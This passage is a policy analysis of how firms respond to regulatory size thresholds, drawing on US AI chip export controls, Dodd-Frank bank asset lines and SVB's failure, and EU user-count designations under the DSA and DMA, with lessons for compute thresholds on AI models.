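In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which restricted chip exports worldwide and, for the first time, exports of the most advanced closed models. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule aimed to maintain American leadership while keeping the technology from people who would use it for weapons, cyberattacks or repression.

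The rule sorted countries into three tiers:

- **Close allies:** the United States and 18 allies could buy chips almost without limit.
- **Most other countries:** each had a default cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.
- **Arms-embargoed countries:** China, Russia and others remained almost entirely shut out.

In the middle tier, a company could buy up to about 1,700 H100s a year without the chips counting against its country's cap. Larger buyers had a strong reason to seek validated end user status. American companies and those from close allies could get one authorisation for data centres around the world, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. The chips they installed would not count against any country's cap, according to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security.

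These companies had to keep at least three-quarters of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. But a large American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could install 70,000 in Malaysia, while all the buyers there without special status had to share 50,000.

A Malaysian company could apply for a national authorisation, with its own allowance that would rise to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. So the rule did not shut out foreign rivals that could qualify, but they had to meet strict security requirements country by country, which is easier for a company that already has a large compliance department.

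The scheme favoured large American cloud companies over local ones. The stated danger explains much of this, since the US government can inspect and punish an American company more easily than a foreign one. The companies' behaviour is also evidence against regulatory capture. Microsoft asked the new administration to remove the caps on the middle tier, and Oracle strongly criticised the rule. Both would have gained an advantage over foreign rivals, but they apparently expected to lose more from slower growth abroad. Nvidia, which sells to all of them, called the rule an overreach.

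In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and allied governments, and dates the formal rescission, which people often place in May 2025, to November 2026.

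The 18 months in between were confusing. Chinese companies had needed licences for their foreign subsidiaries since 2023, and still did. But questions arose over whether they had bought Nvidia's newest chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had to clarify the requirement in May 2026. Quartz (2026) traces the loophole to the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. Industry had pressed for the rule's end, but the loophole probably arose because the government removed the rule before a replacement was ready.

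### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese developer could use chips without importing them. The bureau had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent H100s to a company in Beijing that could not buy them.

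The rule of 19 November 2026 narrowed this gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 757 H100s) to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres already above this threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

In a year, 757 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold for AI models. A Chinese company could use them to train a model the size of DeepSeek V3 in about four months. The rule therefore blocks the largest training runs but still allows some rental.

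To prevent companies from splitting a cluster, the rule adds together data centres that work as one system. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating their Chinese customers' computing from everyone else's. It also suggests that industry comment on the threshold and on how the government adds sites together. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027, which gives companies an open and lawful chance to influence the final threshold.

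The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters if the exporter reports the sale. This brings back the Diffusion Rule's preference in a simpler form. A Malaysian cloud company needs a licence for chips that a qualifying American competitor can install in the same town without one. The risk of diversion is again a reason for the distinction, but the local company bears the delay even if it has never had a Chinese customer.

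### Megaspeed and Congress

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule as the first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia. The scandal concerns sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that lawmakers suspect of passing chips to China, and Jensen Huang's undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Jensen Huang left his post and returned in November, and *Congress scrutinizes Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia as Megaspeed restrictions raise questions* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that his return also drew attention in Congress.

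House members questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 11 hours on 1 December. He admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said the company had not known (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026). He does not believe that Megaspeed diverted chips (Stanciuc, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*, 2026). Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him of wilful blindness (CBS News, *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*, 2026).

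Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, answered questions the next day. Lawmakers from both parties concluded that the company "had no real person in charge" of complying with export controls, in the words of the senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks (*Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say*, 2026). More seriously, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that Teter was asked whether Huang had wanted him to approach the government about Megaspeed as a favour to Alice Huang. He replied that one "must consider the possibility". The committee's Republican majority wrote that summary, and Teter's answer does not prove that Huang wanted this.

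At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren asked why the government had let Nvidia put profits ahead of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The government's role is still unclear. A Republican senator has demanded letters that would show what the Commerce Department had told Nvidia about Megaspeed. The Bureau of Industry and Security normally writes such rules itself, but its announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

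The Megaspeed allegations, if true, describe a different failure from the H20, which Nvidia designed to satisfy the rule. Chips above the performance limit would have reached buyers the rule was meant to exclude, and a more precise limit would not have prevented that.

Members of Congress have proposed several remedies. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. It would give the bureau explicit authority over rented computing power, protecting the November rule from the objection that such services are not exports. The Chip Security Act, which is aimed at smuggling, would require chips to have a way to verify their location. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can block arms sales. An administration could then no longer raise the limit for a favoured product on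 its own, though Nvidia would have reason to lobby more members of Congress.

### What carries over to AI models

Chips are about the easiest AI product to regulate with numerical thresholds. A laboratory can measure a finished chip in isolation, two laboratories should get the same result, and the buyer of an H20 cannot turn it into an H100. A regulator depends on the developer's records to know a model's training compute, and a test before release is less conclusive because users can improve the model afterwards.

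Despite these advantages, the chip limits did not stop Nvidia from selling China chips that the government soon regretted allowing, even though Nvidia reported its specifications honestly. Better audits would not stop an AI developer from training a useful model just below a threshold either. The developer would find this easier than Nvidia did, because it can end a training run early, whereas Nvidia had to produce a new version of a chip each time.

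Nvidia also kept the H20's link speed and memory bandwidth, which the 2023 rule did not measure. AI developers under a compute threshold can similarly use distillation and longer reasoning to improve a model in ways the threshold does not measure. Adding a second measure helps only if the rule covers products that reach either limit. The 2022 rule covered only chips that reached both, so Nvidia could keep the H800's full processing speed and slow only its link.

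The 50% cap in the January 2026 rule has no obvious equivalent for AI models. The cap works because Nvidia wants to sell its best chips at home, where the performance limits do not apply. AI laws in California or the EU cover the home market, so there is no unrestricted version to compare with a suspicious one.

The European Commission's power to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP is the EU equivalent of the H20 letter. The letter let the US government restrict a named product at once, without rewriting the limits. But officials reversed it just as quickly, after private meetings and without publishing a new finding about the risk. A regulator that can designate a model should have to publish its reasons both when it designates one and when it reverses that decision.

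## Bank size lines after the 2008 financial crisis

American banking law has used size thresholds for far longer than AI law has, so economists have had time to measure how firms respond. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010, put extra duties on banks with more than $10 billion in total assets and many more on banks with over $50 billion. Banks report their assets, which are mostly loans and securities, every quarter. Misreporting them is harder than omitting two workers from a French tax return, so a bank that wants to stay below a threshold usually has to stay smaller.

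### What began at $10 billion and $50 billion

Liberty Street Economics' *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), by Donald Morgan and Bryan Yang of the New York Fed, describes three main changes for a bank at the lower line. A new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, begins examining the bank, using a 924-page manual. The bank can charge shops no more than 21 cents plus 0.05% of the price on a debit card purchase, about half the average fee before the cap. Under the original Act, it also had to run a yearly stress test, forecasting its losses in a hypothetical recession, and publish the result.

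The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, set stricter rules for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The rules covered capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) and liquidity (the cash and easily sold assets that cover withdrawals). Each of these banks also had to write a "living will", a plan for closing it down if it failed.

When banks are ranked by size, there is no obvious gap at $50 billion to mark the point where a failure becomes dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (2017) notes that each bank is only slightly larger than the next. Regulators score the largest banks on 12 indicators, including complexity and links to other banks, but those scores have no clear dividing point either. Asset size is therefore a crude proxy for risk, as training compute is. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line*,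 asset size has the advantages of being objective and leaving little room for evasion.

### Waiting below $10 billion

Morgan and Yang counted bank-quarters (one bank's assets in one quarter) between $9 billion and $11 billion. The share below $10 billion rose from 48% in the five years or so before Dodd-Frank to 77% in the five years after. They found no such shift between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion. Banks just below the $10 billion line also became less likely to cross it and stay above it for a year, doing so in 25 of 167 cases (15%) before the Act and 16 of 217 (7%) after it.

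*Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly and charged more for commercial loans. If so, borrowers bear part of the cost of the thresholds.

Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, also found slower growth near $10 billion, but disagree about who bears the cost. They found that the banks took in deposits more slowly and cut back on securities, while small-business lending held up. They point out that Bouwman and colleagues took their interest rates from syndicated loans, which several banks share and the largest banks dominate. They found no increase in two broader measures of loan rates. The banks did earn a lower return on their assets while they stayed below the line.

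The $10 billion line mainly delayed banks' growth. Of 93 banks that had reached $8 billion at some point before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. This is consistent with Morgan and Yang's 7%, because a bank that hesitates for three years adds up to 12 bank-quarters to their count.

### Mergers that carry a bank past the line

When these banks crossed the line, they tended to do it by buying another bank. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Nicoletti explained that much of the new compliance cost is fixed, so a bank wants to spread it over more assets. For example, if compliance costs $5 million a year and a bank's annual profit is 1.6% of its assets, compliance takes about 3% of profit at $10 billion in assets and half that at $20 billion.

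*Bright Lines*, a shorter brief by the same researchers (Nicoletti, Iselin and Ballew, 2018), reports that banks approaching $10 billion became more likely to make an acquisition after Dodd-Frank than similar banks had been before it. They also paid more and chose bigger targets. The 2021 paper adds that the targets were riskier, which runs against the law's aim of making banks safer.

Marsh and Jacobs (2026), in *What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis?*, followed banks that had less than $10 billion in assets in mid-2010 and survived to the end of 2024. Sixty-one of them crossed the $10 billion line.

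| Where the bank ended up | Banks | Median yearly growth | Growth without mergers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $10 billion | Most | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| $10 billion to $50 billion | 57 | 9.9% | 4.6% |
| Above $50 billion | 4 | 17% | About 7% |

At the middle group's rates, a bank with $5 billion in 2010 would have had almost $20 billion by the end of 2024. Without mergers it would have had about $9.6 billion and still been under the line.

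This doesn't prove the line caused the mergers, since banks that buy other banks will cross any line sooner. Ballew and colleagues have better evidence of cause, because they compare the change in behaviour among banks near $10 billion with the change among banks further from that line. But their estimates lose statistical significance once they allow for lasting differences between individual banks, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

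### What the duties cost, and who gained

Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, used the crowd below each line to work out what the duties cost. They looked for the marginal bank, which would do equally well by shrinking to the threshold or by growing to its preferred size and bearing the duties. The cost as a share of profit is then

τ = 1 − (1 + d) × e^(−d),

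where d is the natural logarithm of the bank's preferred size divided by the threshold. At the $10 billion line they put the marginal bank's preferred size at around $11 billion. That makes d = ln(1.1) = 0.095, and τ comes to about 0.43%, close to their unrounded estimate of 0.41%. The cost is small because a bank loses little profit by being slightly smaller than it would like. If only banks within 10% of the line bother to shrink, the duties can't be very expensive.

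The duties at $50 billion added another 0.11%. For a bank of that size, the total was about $4.2 million a year, or the pay of 52 compliance officers. Industry surveys gave much higher figures, from 1.8% to 9.9% of profit, and Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks inflated them to win relief.

Morgan and Yang's figure may be too low. They cite an estimate by Fed economists that the debit-card cap alone cost banks with more than $10 billion in assets about $10 billion a year. Those banks held roughly $12 trillion in assets, so an even split would cost a $10 billion bank about $8 million a year, or 5% of its profit. This split is crude, because some banks issue far more debit cards than others, but $8 million is more than ten times what the model implies for all the duties at that line combined. The model also assumes that banks adjust their size freely, whereas real banks often wait and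 then grow suddenly.

Alvero and colleagues also simulated the banking industry with and without the Act. Banks above $50 billion faced the strictest duties, yet their market share rose because medium-sized banks held back and fewer small ones entered. This is entrenchment without manipulation, but the effect was small, and the number of banks fell by only 0.18%.

### The 2018 law

In May 2018 Congress raised the main line for strict supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion and exempted banks below $100 billion entirely. For banks between $100 billion and $250 billion, it let the Fed keep whichever of the stricter rules it thought a bank's risks justified. In 2019 the Fed kept a light version of the rules for all banks in that range, so large-bank supervision in practice starts at $100 billion, according to the law-firm memo *Visual Memorandum* (Banes, De Ghenghi and colleagues, 2019).

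Siedlarek and Wang (2026), in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework*, set out the resulting steps.

| Total assets | Main duties added under the 2019 rules |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | Fed stress test every two years; some liquidity rules |
| $250 billion | Fed stress test every year; the bank's own test every two years; tighter capital and liquidity rules |
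| $700 billion | The bank's own test every year; capital must reflect price changes in bonds it may sell |

The eight American banks that regulators consider important to the whole world's financial system carry further duties.

When the line rose from $50 billion to $100 billion, the clustering of banks below it moved up too. Before the change, about 75% of quarterly observations of banks between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion. Afterwards that share fell, and banks grew past $50 billion about twice as often. A new cluster formed at around $90 billion and a weaker one below $250 billion, though both involve very few banks. Five banks crossed $100 billion after the change, compared with four before it, so the new line hardly stopped banks from growing.

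Supporters said the law matched the rules to the risk. Opponents expected the benefits to go mainly to the banks it affected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* (2019).

### Silicon Valley Bank

One of those banks was Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology startups and their investors. In March 2015 its chief executive, Greg Becker, sent the Senate Banking Committee a statement asking for a higher threshold. SVB had about $40 billion in assets and expected to cross $50 billion soon. Becker argued that mid-sized banks like his posed no systemic risk, and that the duties would divert money from lending to innovative companies.

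This advocacy was open, and some people with no stake in SVB also thought the line was too low. In 2014 Daniel Tarullo, the Fed governor then overseeing bank supervision, suggested $100 billion. A similarly disinterested case for $250 billion is harder to find.

SVB had $57 billion in assets at the end of 2018, $71 billion a year later, $116 billion at the end of 2020 and $211 billion at the end of 2021. Under the old line, it would have faced the strict rules throughout. Under the new one, it avoided them until its four-quarter average assets passed $100 billion in 2021, when it entered the lightest tier. Its first Fed stress test was due in 2024. California's AI law has a similar lag because it uses the previous year's revenue. Both lags favour the fastest-growing firms.

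SVB put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, its unrealised losses on bonds it meant to hold to maturity were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its capital. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. The government protected every depositor, which officials first estimated would cost the deposit insurance fund about $20 billion.

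In a review published seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed SVB's board and managers first, and then its own supervisors, who were slow to see the weaknesses and slow to force the bank to fix them. It also blamed the looser rules and less assertive supervision after 2018. Under the earlier rules, SVB would have had to meet the full liquidity requirement, and the Fed estimated that the bank would have been about 9% short in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. Still, the Fed concluded that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but "would likely have bolstered the resilience" of SVB, as quoted in Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

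*A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, by the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, accepts the criticism of managers and supervisors but rejects the claim that the 2018 reform was to blame. It instead blames inflation and the Fed's interest-rate rises, but those rises affected every bank and very few failed.

There are better reasons to doubt that the old rules would have been enough. The Fed's stress tests in those years modeled recessions in which interest rates fell, so an earlier test would probably have missed the problem. The old capital rules did not count losses on bonds a bank meant to hold to maturity, and the liquidity requirement was not designed for customers withdrawing a quarter of a bank's deposits in a day. Supervisors had 31 open findings against SVB when it failed and had not made it act on them.

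The higher line therefore probably made the failure more likely and more expensive, without being its main cause. It spared a growing mid-sized firm compliance costs while the public bore more of the risk. The Fed also had the power to apply stricter rules once SVB passed $100 billion, but had decided in advance not to use it.

### Raising the lines again, and indexing them

In July 2023 regulators proposed stricter capital rules for every bank with more than $100 billion in assets, but never adopted them. By early 2025 five regional banks were within $50 billion of the $250 billion line and six more were just below $100 billion, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Federal regulators had become friendlier to mergers. In July 2025 Pinnacle and Synovus, each with around $60 billion or less, agreed to form a bank of about $116 billion. In October Fifth Third, with about $210 billion, agreed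 to buy Comerica and reach about $288 billion. Both deals had other commercial reasons, but they took the banks well past a line, as one would expect from the research on the $10 billion threshold.

Regulators have since begun to change the thresholds themselves. In November 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, raised several of its smaller thresholds and indexed them to consumer prices. Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, brought a bill to index bank thresholds in September 2026, as Williams (2026) reported in *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*. In October the Fed was planning to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards, according to Berry (2026) in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*. The biggest banks showed little enthusiasm when news of the plan first came out, Holloway (2026) observed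 in *Fed weighs raising bank oversight thresholds, Reuters reports*. They are far above any likely threshold, and lower compliance costs for mid-sized banks would help their competitors.

By 1 December the Fed was also considering whether to adjust the fixed-dollar thresholds in its own regulations every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Prices rose about 41% between mid-2010 and the end of 2024, so a bank with $7.2 billion in 2010 could cross the $10 billion line without growing in real terms. Banks can then fairly complain to Congress, and can use the occasion to ask for a much larger increase than inflation justifies. Automatic adjustment removes that occasion for lobbying.

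The choice of index remains open. *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that banks hope for one tied to economic growth. The original $50 billion line would have reached about $70 billion by the end of 2024 if it had followed prices, and $99 billion if it had followed the total size of the economy, because the real economy also grew by about 40% over that period. A price index suits a line meant to spare small firms a fixed cost, but the size of the economy is a better guide if the concern is how much damage one failure could do.

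The starting level matters more than whether the line is indexed to prices or to the size of the economy. By 2018, the $50 billion line would have risen to about $57 billion if indexed to prices or $69 billion if indexed to the economy, but Congress chose $250 billion. SVB would have been well over either indexed line by the end of 2020.

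## User-count lines for online platforms in the European Union

Two European Union laws depend on how many users an online platform has. The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with illegal content and other harms to the public, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) deals with the power of the largest technology companies over the businesses and consumers who rely on them. American banks report their assets every quarter under accounting rules that outsiders can check, but online platforms have no comparable standard for counting their users.

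### Two laws that share a number

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. These services must assess and reduce the risks they create (to children or elections, for example), pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. Companies count their own users and must publish the result every six months. The European Commission then designates the services that reach the threshold, and each has four months to comply.

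The DMA also uses the 45 million user line, but only as one of several tests. A company that passes all of them is presumed to be a "gatekeeper", meaning that businesses can hardly reach consumers without it.

| Test | Figure |
|---|---|
| Size of the company | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year |
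| Spread | The same service in at least three member states |
| Reach of the service | At least 45 million monthly consumers and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| Duration | Reach above both figures in each of the last three years |

A company that passes the thresholds must notify the Commission, and it has six months to comply once it is designated as a gatekeeper. A gatekeeper must, for example, allow rival app stores on its phones and may not favour its own products in rankings. The first six gatekeepers, designated in September 2023, were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft.

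### Telegram's missing figure

In February 2024 the messaging app Telegram reported 41 million monthly users in the EU, 9% below the DSA line. This figure covered only public channels and groups, because the DSA does not treat private messaging as a platform. When the next figure was due in August, Telegram wrote only that it had "significantly fewer than 45 million" users. A Commission official said that leaving out the exact number was a breach of the DSA, according to Bloomberg's *EU builds case to place Telegram under stricter content scrutiny* (2024).

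The Commission was looking for outside evidence at the time. Similarweb, which estimates internet traffic, put Telegram's monthly Android users at 50.7 million in just seven of the 27 EU countries. But it could not tell how many of them opened a public channel, so Telegram's figure could still have been right. A Commission spokesman warned that "we could take all users into account if necessary".

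In July 2026 Telegram was still outside the DSA's top tier, although it had passed a billion users worldwide. Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón (2026) complained about this in *What a Growing Telegram Disinformation Network Reveals About the DSA*. They point out that the Commission's guidance counts anyone exposed to a platform's content, and that anybody can read a public Telegram channel without subscribing. That guidance isn't binding, and the Commission had not used its power under the DSA to adopt a binding method of counting.

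Nobody has shown that Telegram's count was dishonest, although a company invites suspicion when it reports a figure just below a line and then stops reporting figures. Other companies are vague too. Discord, a chat service, says only that its number is "well below 45 million". Several companies have reported figures just over the line, so dishonest counting doesn't seem to be the rule. According to the European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* (very large online platforms and search engines), the gaming platform Roblox declared 46.6 million users, LinkedIn declared 45.2 million logged-in users, and WhatsApp, whose Channels feature closely resembles Telegram's, declared 51.7 million.

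### When a company cannot separate its users

The Commission was stricter with Zalando, a German online fashion shop that sells its own stock and also hosts other sellers. Only the hosting makes it a platform under the DSA. The Commission counted more than 83 million users, while Zalando claimed about 30 million, based on the value of the other sellers' sales. Sales are a poor measure of how many people saw those sellers' listings, since most shoppers look at many things they don't buy.

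In September 2025 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, ruled for the Commission. *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) explains that for some products shoppers saw the same page whoever the seller was, and learned the seller's name only after choosing a size. Zalando could not identify which of its 83 million users had seen other sellers' content, so the Commission could assume that all of them had.

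This rule removes much of the benefit of poor record-keeping, because any doubt counts against the company. It could also support counting all of Telegram's users, if Telegram cannot show how it separates channel readers from people who only send messages. Zalando objects, fairly, that the lack of a common method leads to inconsistent application of the law. It said it would appeal, according to heise online's *Classification as VLOP*. Courthouse News reports that the judges accepted some uncertainty because the same concept of a user has to work for both social networks and shops.

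Amazon declares 181 million EU users, far above the line of 45 million, so it challenged the legality of the line rather than the count. The General Court rejected the challenge in November 2025, holding that marketplaces with more than 45 million users could also pose a risk to society, according to Reuters' *EU court dismisses Amazon's request to scrap EU tech label* (2025). Amazon said it would appeal too.

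The Commission can also replace a company's figure with its own. Pornhub reported 33 million users in 2023, but the Commission concluded that it had more than 45 million and designated it that December. In May 2025 the Commission ended the designation of another pornography site, Stripchat, after finding that its audience was below the line. So the Commission has the power and experience to challenge Telegram's figure. It may lack the evidence, since outside estimates are easier to use for a website than for an app that is mostly private messages.

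### Which ChatGPT users count

OpenAI's reports for ChatGPT counted only people who used its web search. There were 41.3 million of these users a month in the half-year to March 2025, just below the threshold, and 120.4 million in the half-year to September. OpenAI published the second figure even though it was nearly three times the threshold. The remaining dispute was whether ChatGPT was a search engine. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, but ChatGPT writes an answer instead of returning a list of links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that the Commission should look at what the service does for its users, which would make ChatGPT a search engine.

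The Commission reached the same result on 31 August 2026. It called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can answer queries by searching the web, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). By then OpenAI was reporting 159.1 million search users.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. Many conversations involve no web search, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the Commission may yet have to decide how to treat them. The chat function might count as a "related system", in which case OpenAI would have to assess its risks along with those of search. They also think ChatGPT could later become a gatekeeper under the DMA, which covers search engines but doesn't list generative AI as a separate service.

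### Rebutting the gatekeeper presumption

A company that meets the DMA's numerical thresholds can still argue that it is not a gatekeeper. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, argued in 2023 that TikTok was a challenger to Meta and Google, that many of its users also used rival services, and that most of ByteDance's market value came from its business in China. The Commission rejected these arguments without opening an investigation, and the General Court upheld the decision in July 2024. Engadget's *TikTok will still be a 'gatekeeper' under the Digital Markets Act* reports that the court accepted that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018 but found that it had since established itself.

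The main question in the appeal is how much a company must prove. ByteDance said that raising doubts should be enough to force an investigation. On 15 October 2026 Andrea Biondi, an advocate general who advises the Court of Justice, proposed a higher standard. The company's arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses", and it must submit all of them when it notifies the Commission. If they meet that standard, the Commission has to investigate. Biondi recommended that the court dismiss the parts of the appeal he considered. Four days later, before the court had ruled, Schrepel (2026) criticised the opinion in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, objecting that ordinary competition law puts the burden of proof on the authority and lets companies add evidence later, whereas the DMA reverses both.

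That burdens companies, but the DMA would be much slower if the Commission had to prove dominance each time. ByteDance also objected that the law catches fast-growing challengers. According to Courthouse News, the Commission replied that TikTok's explosive growth was exactly the point. ByteDance's objection is weaker because the Commission designated TikTok's main rivals, Instagram and YouTube, on the same day.

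Apple and Microsoft had more success arguing that some of their services met the thresholds but were not important gateways: Apple's iMessage, and Microsoft's Bing search engine, Edge browser and advertising business. The Commission agreed in February 2024 after a five-month investigation. Bing has 119 million EU users, according to the Commission's DSA list, so it counts as a very large search engine under that law, but it is exempt from gatekeeper duties under the Digital Markets Act. This makes sense because Bing competes with a much stronger Google, and gatekeeper duties would have burdened the challenger.

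Rivals also try to use the designation process to their advantage. While the Commission was deciding about iMessage, Google and several European telephone companies urged it to designate the service. They would have gained if Apple had had to open iMessage to other messaging apps, though consumers might have gained too.

None of the DMA's duties applied to iMessage during the investigation. Under the AI Act, a developer that submits a rebuttal must meet all its duties until the Commission accepts its case. A few more months of a closed messaging service do little harm, but the same delay could matter a great deal with a dangerous model.

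### Designation below the line and the ban on splitting

The Commission can also designate a gatekeeper that falls below the numerical thresholds. Apple's tablet operating system, iPadOS, had fewer than 45 million EU users when the Commission opened an investigation in September 2023. The Commission designated it almost eight months later. iPadOS had 11 times the required number of business users, its consumer numbers were close to the threshold and likely to rise, and the Commission found that both groups were locked in.

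The DMA forbids a company to divide a service by contractual, commercial or technical means to avoid the thresholds. Apple argued that its five app stores, for phones, tablets, computers, watches and televisions, were separate services and that only the iPhone store met the thresholds. In July 2026 the General Court held that they were one service because all of them connect app developers with users, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital services* (2026). The dispute was about how to define a service, not about evasion, since Apple had opened the stores for ordinary product reasons, mostly years before anyone proposed the DMA. The ruling still makes evasion harder, because a company can't avoid the thresholds by pointing to differences between devices.

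Meta got Facebook Marketplace, its classified advertising site, below a user-count line by changing the product. Marketplace was on the Commission's first list, but Meta then took steps to keep businesses from selling there. In April 2025 the Commission withdrew the designation because Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users. The businesses Meta turned away lost a place to sell, but the change also reduced businesses' dependence on Meta, which the law was meant to address. With the H20 chip, by contrast, Nvidia kept much of what the American government wanted to restrict.

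### Size and danger

The DMA deliberately places its burdens on incumbents. Its duties can't price a startup out of the market, because a startup doesn't have €7.5 billion in turnover or a market value of €75 billion. Leaving out small companies also does no harm, since the law is about market power and they have little of it. AI safety rules can't use size this way, because a startup with no customers is still dangerous if its model can help someone make a biological weapon.

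The DSA falls in between. Harmful content usually does more damage when more people see it, so a user count is a reasonable proxy for risk. But the count also covers Wikipedia, which has 151 million EU users but is run by a charity, and which few people would call a large, entrenched technology company. It also puts Roblox under the same top tier of duties as YouTube, which has nine times as many users.

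User count is a poor proxy for risk when a mid-sized service has unusually serious problems. Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón found 19 coordinated Telegram channels, each in a different language, that spread pro-Kremlin propaganda and had more than 220,000 subscribers at their peak. Telegram does not have to assess such risks while it stays below 45 million users. The Commission can designate a DMA gatekeeper or an AI model below the numerical threshold, but the DSA does not let it do the same for a risky platform. Designation would not solve everything, since the same researchers also found the content on Facebook, X and TikTok, which already have the heavier duties.

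### What flexible designation costs

ByteDance, Zalando, Amazon and Apple all lost their challenges in the General Court, but the cases took a long time.

| Company | Designated | General Court judgment | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (DMA) | September 2023 | July 2024, under a fast procedure | 10 months |
| Zalando (DSA) | April 2023 | September 2025 | 28 months |
| Amazon (DSA) | April 2023 | November 2025 | 31 months |
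| Apple, App Store (DMA) | September 2023 | July 2026 | 34 months |

The lawsuits did little to reduce the public's protection, because the companies generally had to comply while they waited. Amazon won a temporary exemption from publishing a register of its advertisements, but a higher court ended it after six months. The companies and the Commission bore most of the expense of the lawsuits. Compliance is also expensive. Meta said in 2023 that more than 1,000 people were working on the DSA, a number that a company the size of Zalando could hardly match.

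The Commission also charges designated services a yearly fee for their supervision, based partly on their user numbers. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission had set its counting method through the wrong kind of legal act. The court gave the Commission up to a year to fix this. If the Commission had adopted a binding counting method for all purposes at the start, it might have avoided this case and part of Zalando's.

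Delays before designation do more harm, because the heavier duties don't apply in the meantime. Meta first reported more than 45 million users for WhatsApp Channels in February 2025, and the Commission designated the service 11 months later. The Commission had hoped to designate ChatGPT in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*, but took until the end of August, ten months after OpenAI reported 120.4 million users. ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox have until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Epoch AI expects frontier AI capabilities to become widely available in less than a year, so if a regulator took this long to designate a dangerous model, other developers might already have released equally capable ones.

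## Japanese fuel-economy classes and US merger notification

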